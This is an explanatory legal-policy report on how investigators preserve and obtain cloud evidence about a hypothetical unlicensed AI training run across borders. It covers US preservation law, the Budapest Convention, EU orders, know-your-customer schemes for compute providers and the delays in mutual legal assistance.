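A preservation request obliges a provider to keep existing data while investigators obtain the authority to see it. The provider does not disclose the data at this stage, so the legal requirements are lighter than for a production order.

In the United States, section 2703(f) of title 18 of the federal code (official text on GovInfo) requires a provider to preserve records "in its possession" when a governmental entity asks. No judge has to approve the request. The provider must keep the records for 90 days, and for another 90 if the entity renews the request.

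Under this wording, a request made on the tenth day of a 30-day training run covers only the records that exist by then, so the investigator has to ask again when the run ends. The provision also does not forbid the provider from telling its customer about the request, and the customer could then delete any longer logs in its own storage. An investigator who needs secrecy should check whether she can get a separate court order requiring it.

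The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, argues that the provision lets the government seize private data without a warrant. It describes a case in which investigators had e-mails preserved and then took nine months to get a warrant for them. The objection is persuasive for private messages but much weaker for a company's chip-hours, which reveal little about anyone's private life. It would be somewhat stronger if the request also covered the model's weights.

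A French investigator cannot use section 2703(f) herself, because "governmental entity" means an American one. She can ask the United States to use it for her under the Budapest Convention, whose formal title is the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001). The process has several steps:

1. She prepares a preservation request under Article 29 of the convention. It names the offence, summarises the facts, identifies the data and the provider as far as she can, and states that France intends to follow up with a formal MLA request.
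2. The French contact point sends it to the American one. Article 35 requires every member to have a contact point that is available at all hours.
3. An American authority tells the provider to preserve the data. Article 16 requires each member to have a power of this kind in its own law.
4. The preservation must last at least 60 days, to give France time to send the formal request. Once the United States has received it, the data must stay preserved until the United States decides on it.

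If preserved traffic data show that a provider in another country helped carry the communication, Article 30 of the convention also requires the requested state to promptly disclose enough data to identify that provider. This could help the investigator find a third site that she did not know about. The article is about communications, however, so it fits data moving between sites better than records of chip use.

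Besides passing on requests, the contact points give technical and legal advice and help to locate suspects, according to Eurojust's *24/7 Points of Contact under Article 35 of the Budapest Convention* (2024). They can act in any criminal case with electronic evidence, even a murder, so a licensing offence would qualify. The network was modelled on one that the G7 group of large economies set up in 1998, mainly to preserve data until a formal request could follow.

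By November 2025, 81 members of the convention had contact points, most of them in police forces, according to the Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2025). The Council of Europe tests twice a year whether they answer. Investigators could make more use of the network. In a 2023 survey of EU police officers that Eurojust cites, a third said their department had sent requests through it, and 40 percent did not know whether their department had.

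The network does not include every country that matters for AI. The Council of Europe's list of members includes France and the United States, but not Singapore or Malaysia. Singapore attended the network's 2024 meeting as one of several states preparing to join the convention. Until it joins, the investigator can ask Singapore's police to help preserve the reseller's records, but this treaty does not oblige them to help.

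Article 25 of the UN convention on cybercrime, in the text on the Cyber Policy Portal, contains a similar power. It allows preservation for up to 90 days and lets states allow renewal. It also requires states to be able to make the provider keep the preservation confidential, a power that section 2703(f) does not give.

Within the EU, the investigator can deal with the provider directly. The EU regulation on electronic evidence, which the legal database Lexaris reproduces, creates a European Preservation Order. A prosecutor can issue one for any kind of data and any criminal offence, if a similar order would be possible in a domestic case. The prosecutor can therefore have usage logs preserved even when the offence's maximum sentence is too short to allow an EU order requiring the provider to hand them over.

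The preservation order goes to the provider's designated office or legal representative in another member state and lasts 60 days. The investigator can extend it by 30 days if she needs more time to issue a request for the data, which can be an EU production order or a formal request to another state. Once she confirms that she has issued the request, the provider must keep the data for as long as necessary, however long the request takes to arrive. If she is ready to ask for the data at once, she can skip the preservation order, because a production order also requires the provider to preserve the data as soon as it receives the order.

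A company that only rents out chips might argue that the regulation doesn't apply to it, because the regulation covers services that store or process data only if storage is "a defining component" of the service. Large clouds would have trouble making this argument because they sell storage alongside chips. A small provider whose customers bring their own data and take everything away at the end would have a better chance.

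### How evidence disappears anyway

Suppose the American provider in the invented case keeps each administrative log entry for 90 days. The customer starts the machines on day 0 and deletes them on day 30. By day 120, the provider's ordinary log of the run is gone. A production order reaches the provider on day 240, after a slow MLA request. The table shows what is left by then, depending on when the preservation request arrived and whether anyone renewed it after 90 days.

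| Day | Request on day 40, renewed once | Request on day 40, not renewed | Request on day 105, renewed once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Provider preserves the full log | Provider preserves the full log | No request yet |
| 90 | Log safe | Log safe | First entries expire |
| 105 | Log safe | Log safe | Provider preserves days 15 to 30 |
| 130 | Renewal extends protection | Provider may delete the log | Partial log safe |
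| 220 | Provider may delete the log | No protection | Partial log safe until day 285 |
| 240 | Log may be gone | Log may be gone | Provider hands over days 15 to 30 |

The investigator who waited until day 105 lost the log entry that shows when the machines started. The surviving half of the log shows that the customer deleted 512 machines on day 30, but not how long they had been running. Unless the bill shows earlier use, she can prove only 15 days at this provider. Adding the full shares from the other two providers gives about 1.06 × 10^25 operations, barely over the threshold. If the true utilisation was 37 percent instead of 40, the total would be below the threshold.

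The investigator who acted on day 40 preserved the log in time but could still lose it. Renewing once gave her 180 days, but the production order took 200. Under the Budapest Convention, the United States has to keep the data preserved once it has received France's formal request. But section 2703(f) mentions only one additional period of 90 days, so she should not assume that the provider will keep the log after day 220 unless someone contacts it. She needs to send the formal request well before then and ask the American authorities to confirm that the preservation is still in force.

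The EU order is safer in this respect. If the investigator sent one to the provider in the other member state on day 40, she would have until day 100 to issue her request for the data, or day 130 with the extension. Once she confirmed that she had issued the request, she would not lose the log because of a slow reply.

The reseller's records in Singapore are at the greatest risk of being lost. If the reseller keeps them for only 90 days and nobody there agrees to preserve them, they could be gone before a formal request arrives. The investigator should send separate preservation requests for the reseller's records and for those of the company that ran the machines, even before she knows which company has the customer's name.

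## Customer identity records: what cloud providers must know

A provider can hand over only the information it has collected, whatever a treaty requires. In the invented case, all three providers might answer the investigator in full and still supply only a company name, an e-mail address and a card number. If none of them asked who owned the company when it opened its accounts, a court order can't get that information from them later.

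Banks have had to ask such questions for decades. Most proposals for cloud providers copy the banks' procedure, called know your customer (KYC).

### What banks ask and what compute providers ask

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes what US law requires of banks. A bank must identify its customers and verify what they say. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, defines these as people who own or control at least 25 percent of a company, or who have substantial control over it in some other way. The bank must then monitor the account and report suspicious activity to FinCEN.

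A compute provider under no special duty does some of this for its own reasons.

| Step | Bank | Compute provider |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Records the customer's legal identity | Records a name, contact details and a means of payment |
| Verify | Checks documents or official registers | Often checks only that the payment works |
| Find the owners | Must ask who owns or controls a company | Has little reason to ask |
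| Monitor | Looks for transactions that do not fit the customer | Measures use for billing and looks for fraud |
| Report | Must report suspicious activity | Usually has no duty to report |

Egan and Heim point out that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, which may already do something like a KYC check to make sure the customer can pay. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, each share of the invented run would cost about $7.4 million, so the customer would probably have had to talk to someone at the provider. But a credit check only shows whether a customer has money, so a well-funded shell company would pass.

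### Egan and Heim's proposal

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to require full KYC checks only for customers who use a very large amount of computing power. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the number of operations used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the most advanced models in 2023, and reviewing it regularly. Only a handful of models would have exceeded it at the time. Providers could apply the threshold using only their billing data.

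For each customer above the threshold, the provider would keep:

- the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, directors and board members;
- the full name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and identity number of key staff and every beneficial owner;
- a general description of what the computing power is for, and details of anyone to whom the customer sublets it;
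- a record of whether the provider granted or refused access.

The provider would check these details against government registers. It would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile, for example because it was on a sanctions list, had strong links to a country of concern or could not explain where its money came from. Other customers' records would stay with the provider until an investigator asked for them.

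Providers would also watch for customers who reach the threshold gradually. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached it without passing the checks would lose access.

Whether this would have caught the invented customer depends on how the provider counts. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 operations. At 40 percent utilisation, each of the three providers would count 42 percent of that, so none would issue even the first warning. If a provider instead assumed the chips ran at full rated speed, it would count 1.06 × 10^25 operations for the same rental. It would issue warnings on days 15 and 23, and the customer would cross the threshold on day 29 of 30. If the customer had booked all 30 days in advance, the provider could have done the checks before the run began. A law of this kind therefore has to specify the counting method as well as the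 threshold.

Splitting a run this way resembles structuring in banking. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers broke up their deposits to avoid the reports, which is now a crime in itself. Egan and Heim suggest that compute providers could compare customers using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the names two lists have in common. US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, so Egan and Heim ask the government for guidance on it.

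The comparison would fail if the customer had used a different company at each provider, unless the lists also named beneficial owners. Ownership records are therefore useful even before an investigation starts, because they may be all that connects the three accounts.

### The US rules

President Trump signed the first US order on this subject on 19 January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia had broken into government networks in the SolarWinds attack. The order required the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign account holders, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). The work stalled after industry objected. In October 2023, President Biden's order on AI extended the plan to foreign resellers and added a duty to report foreign customers who train large models. Heim and Egan note that the order's initial threshold was 10^26 operations,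 which is about eight times the size of the whole invented run.

The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) describes its two main parts. The first, an identity programme, would require providers to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and IP addresses, and to try to identify the beneficial owners. Under the second, when a provider or its reseller learned that a foreign customer was going to train a large model, it would have to report the expected computing power, the start and end dates, and information about the model and the customer's security. The government could also order a provider to close a malicious customer's account.

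Such reports would give investigators much of what they now have to piece together from invoices and logs. But the Biden administration left office without finalising the rule. On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked the 2023 order, the basis for the training reports. His own 2021 order stayed in force, so the Commerce Department could still introduce the identity programme, but it appears never to have done so.

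The US government has since used export controls to require customer checks. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), some licences to export advanced chips to China require the recipient to use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide a large amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres must check whether their customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from those places.

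The Commerce Department concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The new rule narrows that position by controlling the chips inside the data centre.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. Each provider in the invented case rented out more than five times as many. Unlike the 10^26 figure, this threshold measures capacity, so a customer cannot stay below it by renting for a shorter time.

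Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold also applies across "linked data centres", which share work as a single system. It also covers a data centre that takes on such customers after receiving its chips. Data centres that already had such customers when the rule appeared have 90 days to obtain a licence.

This rule requires providers to ask almost exactly what an investigator looking into chip exports to China needs to know. It is much less useful to the investigator in Paris. A provider that establishes that its customer's parent company is in Lyon has found out what the rule requires, and may have no reason to record who the shareholders are. The rule also works by controlling exports, so it seems not to cover chips that never leave the United States.

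Congress may go further by letting the Commerce Department regulate remote access directly. The Remote Access Security Act, which would grant that power (Crowell & Moring, 2026), passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. Senators had introduced their own version in December 2025, and the IAPS think-tank brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that its definition of cloud services is too narrow. The bill was still moving through Congress on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

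The Act would give the department power to regulate, and any duty to identify customers would depend on how the department used that power. Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would allow but not require providers to report suspected misuse, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

### Duties in other countries

Some countries already require identity checks for cloud customers in general. China's 2022 law against telecom and online fraud requires providers of cloud services and server hosting to obtain customers' real identities. India's computer emergency response team went further the same year, directing cloud providers to keep customers' verified names and addresses, the dates and purpose of the rental, and the customer's "ownership pattern" for five years after the contract ends. The Indian rules are close to what Egan and Heim proposed,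 but they have no threshold.

The EU's AI Act puts no such duty on a company that only rents out machines. British authorities have begun to supervise large cloud providers, but PYMNTS's *UK Regulators Put Big Cloud Under Bank-Style Oversight* (2026) describes the purpose as protecting the resilience of the financial system. This supervision concerns whether the service keeps running and gives a provider no new reason to find out who owns its customers.

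Singapore and Malaysia are harder to assess, because a duty to identify customers could be part of a licence or a telecoms rule. The investigator should ask the local police what the provider had to collect. Even if local law requires nothing, American export controls may have led the provider to check customers' identities. The November rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to either country, or to Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

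### Resellers, shell companies and other people's money

A reseller, like the one in Singapore, may be the only company that knows the customer, so the 2024 proposal would have made US providers responsible for their foreign resellers' identity checks. The providers would also have had to certify those checks to the government every year, as the law firm Baker Botts explains. In the invented case, this would have helped if the chips' owner were American, but the proposal would not have applied to the owner or the reseller if the owner were a Singaporean or Malaysian company.

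The November rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so a data centre cannot satisfy it by recording only the reseller's name. Under US export law, a company that deliberately avoids learning a fact may count as knowing it, so the data centre has good reason to ask the reseller about its customers, though the reseller could still lie.

Everyone may know a shell company's correct name without knowing who controls it. Suppose a holding company owns half of the invented developer. A man who owns 60 percent of the holding company indirectly owns 30 percent of the developer and counts as a beneficial owner under the 25 percent test. If he owned 40 percent, his indirect share would be 20 percent, and he would count only if someone noticed that he controlled the developer. The percentage is easy to check, but owners can easily stay below the threshold. Proving control usually takes messages or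 witnesses.

If the developer is an EU company, the investigator can look up its beneficial owners in the register kept by its member state. Egan and Heim hoped that a similar American register, due to start in January 2024, would make shell companies less useful. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners, so the American register will not identify the person behind a Delaware company.

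US chip rules use a different test. Since November 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, they have required a licence to export advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the buyer is elsewhere. This stops a Chinese company from avoiding the rule simply by setting up a shell company in Singapore. The test works less well when the owner is an individual, who has no headquarters, although under the November rule data centres should also look for ownership or control by persons in the listed countries.

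A customer can also pass every identity check and pay with someone else's money. The payment may come from an accountant's card or through a payment processing firm. The provider's records then show the intermediary, and only the bank or the payment firm knows whose money it was. Egan and Heim would treat an unclear source of funds as a warning sign and let the provider demand an explanation. Without such a rule, a provider has little reason to ask once it has been paid.

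### Following the payment

Banks have to verify their customers' identities, so the investigator may learn more from the company's bank than from its cloud provider. International standards set by the Financial Action Task Force also require banks to keep transaction records for at least five years, long after many usage logs have been deleted.

Each participating country has a financial intelligence unit, an office that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. Egan and Heim count 166 units that exchange information through the Egmont Group. If the reseller in Singapore received its money from a local bank account, France's unit, Tracfin, could ask its Singaporean counterpart who held the account. The two units can deal with each other without going through a court or a justice ministry.

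The answer normally comes as intelligence. Under the Egmont Group's principles, the unit that receives information needs the sender's permission before using it for a new purpose or passing it on. Even if Tracfin gets permission to tell the investigator, it may not be able to let her use the reply in court. She would still need a formal request to get the bank's own records, but she could now name the bank, the account and the dates, which would make the request much easier to carry out.

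These units also work on money laundering, the crimes that produce the money, and the financing of terrorism. Chip smuggling falls within that work because smugglers earn money from it. An illegal training run mostly costs money, so the request would be stronger if the funds came from fraud or if the developer had sold access to the finished model.

A low maximum sentence is less of an obstacle here. Under the international standard, countries that define the underlying crimes by their maximum sentence must include those punishable by more than a year in prison. An offence with a two-year maximum could therefore qualify, even though that maximum would be too low for several of the faster ways to obtain electronic evidence.

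Payment records are a poor measure of how much computing a customer bought. If an investigator finds a payment of $7.4 million and knows only that the market price is $2 to $4 per chip-hour, the customer could have bought anywhere from 1.85 million to 3.7 million chip-hours. That range is far too wide for a case that depends on a threshold. The investigator needs the payment record to identify the customer and the invoice to show what they bought.

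### Objections to identity checks

The privacy objection is strongest when a scheme covers every customer. Allison and Triolo report that French AI experts warned President Macron that the US plans threatened privacy and trade secrets. One reply is that identity checks do not require access to code or data. Another is that the rules would affect only the few foreign companies able to train the most advanced models. The second reply applies to the training reports and to Egan and Heim's scheme, but not to the identity programme in the 2024 proposal. That programme covered foreign customers of US cloud services generally, which could include a student in Lyon renting one server for her website. Egan and Heim suggest a compromise, with light checks for everyone and full checks above the threshold. The full checks matter most to an investigator, and a government could introduce them on their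 own.

Cost also depends on who is covered. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. A scheme for large training runs would cost far less because it would cover few customers. The checks would also cost very little compared with renting the compute, which would come to about $22 million for the hypothetical run at the assumed price.

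The history of bank reporting suggests that enforcing identity checks at compute providers would be harder than paying for them. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports rose sharply. If nobody inspects the records compute providers collect, investigators may find that customers' identity details were never verified.

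Strict rules in one country could also drive customers to providers elsewhere. Heim and Egan raised this risk in 2023 and recommended common international standards. They also pointed out that the United States could back such standards by threatening to withhold chips. The November rule uses some of that power by threatening import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion. A customer who moves to a Chinese cloud will still face identity checks, but a French investigator would be much less likely to see the results.

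Allied governments worry that the United States would learn which of their companies were training models and could cut them off. Allison and Triolo compare this concern to the hostile reaction in France to the CLOUD Act. They propose that developers report large training runs to their own governments, which would share selected information under agreed rules. American providers would only confirm that a customer had made its report.

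This arrangement would suit the investigator in Paris better than the American proposal. The French authorities would already have reports from honest developers, and a provider that could not confirm a report would have reason to ask questions while the machines were still running. It would work only if the provider knew which government the customer had to report to, and for a shell company that again means finding out who owns it.

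## Mutual legal assistance: the steps of a request and where the time goes

Even if the American provider in the invented case knows its customer's name and has preserved the logs, the investigator in Paris cannot make it hand them over. The traditional way to get them is mutual legal assistance (MLA), in which American officials obtain them at France's request.

The first US mutual legal assistance (MLA) treaty, with Switzerland, took effect in 1977, when evidence was on paper. According to Eurojust's *Growing number of data requests and complex legal landscape among key challenges* (2026), more than half of all criminal investigations now include a cross-border request for electronic evidence. In a survey for Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026), 63 percent of the EU judges and prosecutors who responded named MLA among their main methods of getting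 data from foreign providers in 2024. More named the European Investigation Order, but it does not apply in the United States.

### The route of one request

A French prosecutor or investigating judge has to sign the request, and police cannot send it themselves. It must identify the offence, set out the facts, name the account and the period, and explain how each record would help the case. A translator then puts it into English. The translation needs care because an American lawyer will later draft court papers from it.

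The request goes to the central authority in the French justice ministry, which forwards it to its American counterpart, the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs. Only some central authorities check a request before they forward it.

According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Criminal Division’s Process for Incoming Mutual Legal Assistance Requests* (2021), the Office of International Affairs then gives the request a case number and assigns it to one of two teams. A cyber team handles electronic evidence from providers, and the other team handles everything else, such as bank records and witness statements. If the investigator wants both the provider's logs and the bank records behind the $7.4 million payment, she needs both teams, so she may do better to send two requests.

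A lawyer on the cyber team checks whether the request satisfies the treaty and US law. The office allows two to four weeks for this. If facts are missing, the lawyer sends questions back to Paris, and more time passes while someone there finds the answers.

Next, the lawyer applies to a court. Until 2009, the application had to go to the district where the evidence was, so the office depended on federal prosecutors all over the country. A law passed that year, section 3512 of title 18, lets a federal judge issue an order based on a foreign request alone. It also lets the office apply in Washington, wherever the provider is. At the time of the audit, the office still referred some of this work to federal prosecutors in northern California, where many providers are based.

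American officials then serve the order on the provider, often with a secrecy order that stops it from telling the customer. The provider's staff find and export the records. The machines' location in Malaysia no longer matters. In a 2019 speech in London, *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Richard W. Downing Delivers Remarks*, Downing recalled that while the Microsoft case was in the courts, many large providers refused to disclose data they stored abroad. The United States therefore could not carry out some foreign requests until Congress passed the CLOUD Act.

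The FBI has a unit that works on every incoming request for electronic evidence. If a request needs a search warrant, an agent from the unit swears to the facts in the application. Contractors later review what the provider produces and remove anything the warrant does not describe. How long the review takes depends on the volume and language of the material. Account records for one customer might take an afternoon, while several terabytes of code, data and messages in French could take months.

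Finally, the Office of International Affairs sends the files back to the investigator through the French justice ministry. She should ask at the start for a signed statement that the records are authentic. A Canadian respondent told Europol and Eurojust that getting a sworn statement was the main complication with records that providers hand over voluntarily.

### The American test for each kind of record

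How much evidence the request must contain depends on what the investigator asks for. Under the Stored Communications Act, the records in the invented case would probably be classified as follows.

| Records | US order | What the request has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name and address, bank card or account, start of the contract, login times and IP addresses | Subpoena | The records are relevant to the investigation |
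| Itemised bills, logs of machines started and deleted, data moved, readings of chip use | Court order under section 2703(d) | Specific facts give reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation |
| Code, training data, model weights, log files in the customer's own storage | Search warrant | Probable cause: the account probably contains evidence of a crime |

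The relevance standard is easy to meet, but for a foreign request a judge normally has to appoint someone to collect the evidence, usually the government lawyer handling the request, before that person can demand the records. One member of the American staff told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that foreign officials tend to assume, wrongly, that an attorney can simply order a company to produce documents.

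An order under section 2703(d) requires more, namely specific facts that show why the logs are material. If the French request said only that the police suspect a company of unlicensed training, and asked for all its data, an American judge would not learn why the logs matter. The request would supply such facts if it said that a former engineer told the police that the company rented 4,096 chips from each of three providers in the same month, that the company's bank paid this provider $7.4 million, and that whether anyone broke the law depends on the total amount of computing.

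The same request might well fail the test for a warrant. A warrant requires convincing the judge that evidence of a crime is probably in that particular account, but the engineer may not know where the company kept its code or whether the company deleted everything when the rental ended.

Another member of the American staff observed that many countries that ask for content can meet the standard for a 2703(d) order but not for a warrant. An investigator who asks only for identity and usage records doesn't have to meet the warrant standard. She should also save time at other stages, because no FBI agent has to swear to an application and contractors have no content to filter. At the time of the audit, 4 of the 16 lawyers on the cyber team could file applications for 2703(d) orders without their supervisor's approval, which every search warrant required.

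In the French licensing case, she could use only a subpoena or a 2703(d) order. Section 3512 allows a search warrant for a foreign case only if the conduct would be punishable in the United States by more than a year in prison, and no American law makes unlicensed training a crime. Section 3512 sets no such condition for a subpoena or a 2703(d) order. Without a warrant, she could not get the code or the weights, however strong her evidence was, and would have to estimate utilisation without the developer's own training records.

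In a case about stolen trade secrets, the investigator can obtain content, and it may be the most important evidence. She can still request account records and logs first, then request content once the logs have shown where the customer stored data. If she asks for everything in one request, the records and logs may be delayed until the content, which is harder to get, is ready too.

### How long requests take

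The best-known figure for how long requests take dates back to a 2013 US government review, which found that they took about ten months, and some much longer. *The CLOUD Act and Transatlantic Trust*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites this review.

The FBI's part has become faster since then. Before the FBI created its special unit in 2015, it took 12 to 18 months on average to send results to the Office of International Affairs. Between December 2016 and May 2020, the average was about four months. The older FBI figure is longer than the review's average for the whole procedure, so the two must cover different sets of requests, and subtracting one from the other would be misleading. The four-month average is for each item, such as one account or one interview, so a request that covers several accounts could take longer.

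The office had about 4,500 unfinished requests in 2013 and nearly 6,300 in February 2016. By May 2018 it had cut them to about 3,800, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the total had generally grown since. It is hard to tell from these figures how long any one request waited. The office opened nearly 70 percent more cases in fiscal year 2020 than in 2014, so requests may have moved faster even when the backlog was the same size.

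More recent evidence is less exact. The Department of Justice's *Performance Budget FY 2027 Congressional Submission*, from 2026, says that the office "cannot keep up with the ever-growing demand" and warns that the growing number and complexity of requests could mean longer waits for domestic and foreign partners.

European officials complain about the same thing. Europol and Eurojust asked EU judges and prosecutors to pick the three main problems they faced in 2024 when seeking electronic evidence from non-EU countries.

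| Problem | Share who picked it |
|---|---|
| The procedure takes too long | 73 percent |
| No timely reply in urgent cases | 38 percent |
| Partial replies | 37 percent |
| Providers keep data too briefly or not at all | 33 percent |
| Hard to know what data to ask for | 30 percent |
| Hard to draft the request | 14 percent |

Only 63 people answered, all volunteers, and their answers covered every country outside the EU, not just the United States. Requests to EU countries can be slow too. When Europol and Eurojust asked officials from outside the EU similar questions, 67 percent said that MLA with EU countries took too long.

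In the same survey, 41 percent of the EU respondents had found that foreign data was already gone when they submitted their request. That data was lost while investigators were still gathering facts or drafting, so faster work in Washington would not have saved it. The remedy for this kind of loss is a prompt preservation request.

### Causes of delay

When the Office of International Affairs asked Congress for fiscal year 2015 funding, it said the delays occurred because many foreign requests did not meet the probable cause standard and because the office and the federal prosecutors who helped it had too few people.

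Its staff still put much of the blame on weak requests six years later. One told the auditors that even some of the most sophisticated partners often need at least one round of further questions. Yet only 14 percent of the European respondents picked drafting as a main problem, although the survey explicitly mentioned probable cause. Both groups may be describing the same delays. A prosecutor who sends a thin request and hears nothing for months until a list of questions arrives may blame the slow reply, even though the American lawyer had to ask for missing information.

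The office tried to prevent this by holding 238 training sessions or consultations in 65 countries between September 2016 and December 2019. But the lawyers who taught had their own cases waiting. The benefits of training also fade, because foreign officials change jobs and a local prosecutor may send a request to the United States only once in a career.

There is strong evidence that the office was short of staff. Congress gave the FBI and federal prosecutors extra money for this work in 2015, but the office had to rely on a one-time transfer of $13.5 million and did not get a permanent increase until 2019. A hiring freeze was in place for much of the time in between. From April 2018 to September 2020, the office hired 80 people and lost 79. In 2013 it had considered 120 to 150 cases a manageable load for one lawyer. By April 2021, 27 of the 28 lawyers on the two teams for incoming requests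 had more than that. The auditors found that the office tended to have fewer pending cases when it had more staff, but noted that this does not prove cause.

Hiring more staff does little if they have other priorities. Before the reforms of 2015, the office treated incoming requests as its least urgent work, behind extraditions and requests that supported American cases, and some waited for years. In 2013 Latvia's prosecutor general held a press conference to criticise the United States for the delays.

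The reforms then came close to testing this. The FBI used its new money to set up a unit for foreign requests, and its average time fell by at least two thirds. The federal prosecutors' office in Washington, DC, received eight new posts for the same purpose but did not assign anyone to foreign requests alone. It remained so slow that the Office of International Affairs stopped sending it requests for electronic evidence at the end of 2019 and took over the posts. The comparison is rough, since the FBI had no systematic process before 2015, but it suggests that foreign requests are handled faster when some staff work on nothing else.

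The office's priorities could again become a problem for foreign requests. According to the 2026 budget request, more American prosecutors now call on the office because of the administration's campaign against transnational criminal organisations. Most of the recent successes listed there involve bringing cartel leaders and other fugitives to the United States. A French request for the billing records of an AI company would have to compete with this work.

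Other causes of delay were smaller, and the office could reduce them. One supervisor had to approve nearly everything the cyber team filed in court, which one lawyer called "the number one factor slowing down our productivity". In August 2020 the office got permission to appoint a deputy to share this work. After the Justice Department changed its policy on long secrecy orders in October 2017, the office also paused its referrals to northern California until it had a new approval procedure. The caseload there fell from 437 in fiscal year 2017 to 273 in fiscal year 2018, partly because the FBI in San Francisco was also short of agents.

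The office's case database dated from 1999, and staff wasted time copying e-mails into it by hand. An attempt to replace it cost $3.57 million before concerns about data privacy ended the project. The Department of Justice reports that a new system replaced a 20-year-old one at the office, presumably this database, in the 2025 fiscal year. The old database could not reliably show how long a request spent at each step, so any ranking of the causes of delay before 2021 depends heavily on what staff remembered.

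### Ways to save time under the existing rules

The simplest way to save time is to send the request electronically. The 2003 agreement between the EU and the United States allows requests and replies by e-mail, with formal confirmation afterwards if the receiving state wants it. This avoids postal delays, which may account for a week or two out of ten months.

The investigator can save more time by avoiding a round of questions. France has a liaison magistrate in Washington, a French judge or prosecutor who works alongside American officials and knows what they need. The magistrate can read a draft before Paris sends it, warn if the facts will not support a warrant, and later find out who is handling the request. The cyber team's lawyers also advise foreign prosecutors on American standards.

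Urgent requests can be answered quickly when the case is grave enough. In May 2024 gunmen killed two French prison officers while freeing Mohamed Amra, a drug trafficker, from a prison van. The Department of Justice reports that its Office of International Affairs carried out dozens of French requests, covering more than 175 accounts, and that this helped the police to find him. He was arrested in Romania in February 2025, so at least some of the answers must have arrived within nine months. An investigator with an AI case cannot count on the same treatment, but she can support a request for urgency with a reason and a date, for example that a suspect's detention expires on 1 March or that the provider will delete its logs on day 220. Special emergency procedures are reserved for threats to life and safety.

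Joint investigation teams remove the need for most requests between their members. Two or more states agree to investigate particular crimes together for a limited time, often with money and advice from Eurojust. The members share evidence directly, and if the French members need records from the Netherlands, their Dutch colleagues obtain them as they would in a Dutch case. France and the Netherlands used a joint team in 2020 to investigate EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals. The United States can join such a team under the 2003 agreement.

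A joint team works best when each country has a crime of its own to investigate. Chip smuggling could qualify, because the same false declarations may break both American and European law. American prosecutors could then get the provider's records with a grand jury subpoena and ask a court for permission to share them with the French. In the hypothetical licensing case, American prosecutors have nothing to investigate, so they are unlikely to join a team.

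Police forces also share information without a formal request. An FBI agent who comes across the French company during a smuggling case can tell the police in Paris that it has an account with a certain provider. The FBI cannot use this channel to force the provider to produce anything, but the tip, like one from a financial intelligence unit, can make the formal request more precise.

The investigator can also ask the provider to hand over records voluntarily. American law generally lets a provider give a foreign authority records other than content, and 59 percent of the EU respondents in the survey by Europol and Eurojust used voluntary requests as one of their main methods in 2024. A French respondent said that French courts accept evidence from such requests as long as it is clear that the provider was free to refuse. Large consumer platforms answer thousands of voluntary requests a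 year. A company that rents out chips may never have received one and may not want to volunteer the records of a customer who has just paid it $7.4 million.

### Judicial review and its price

Some of the delay protects people. The customer usually does not know about the request and so cannot object, and before any trial the American judge may be the only independent person in the United States who reviews it. Downing said that every American search warrant needs probable cause, an independent judge's approval and a strict limit on its scope. He doubted that more than a few countries, if any, hold their own police to the same standard. A French start-up that rents machines from an American company therefore gets some extra protection against the French state.

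The FBI's filtering also protects the customer. If a warrant covers one training run, the provider's export might also contain the weights of an unrelated model. Without a filter, those weights would end up in a French case file, where defence lawyers, experts and clerks could access them. Keeping them out seems to justify a few extra months, at least if the provider has preserved the evidence.

The time before a judge sees the request is much harder to defend. Most of the causes of delay in the audit arise before that point, including too many cases per lawyer, missing facts and requests waiting on a single supervisor. A request gets no extra scrutiny from waiting three months in a queue. A lawyer with more than 200 cases probably also checks each one less carefully, so hiring more lawyers could make the procedure faster and safer.

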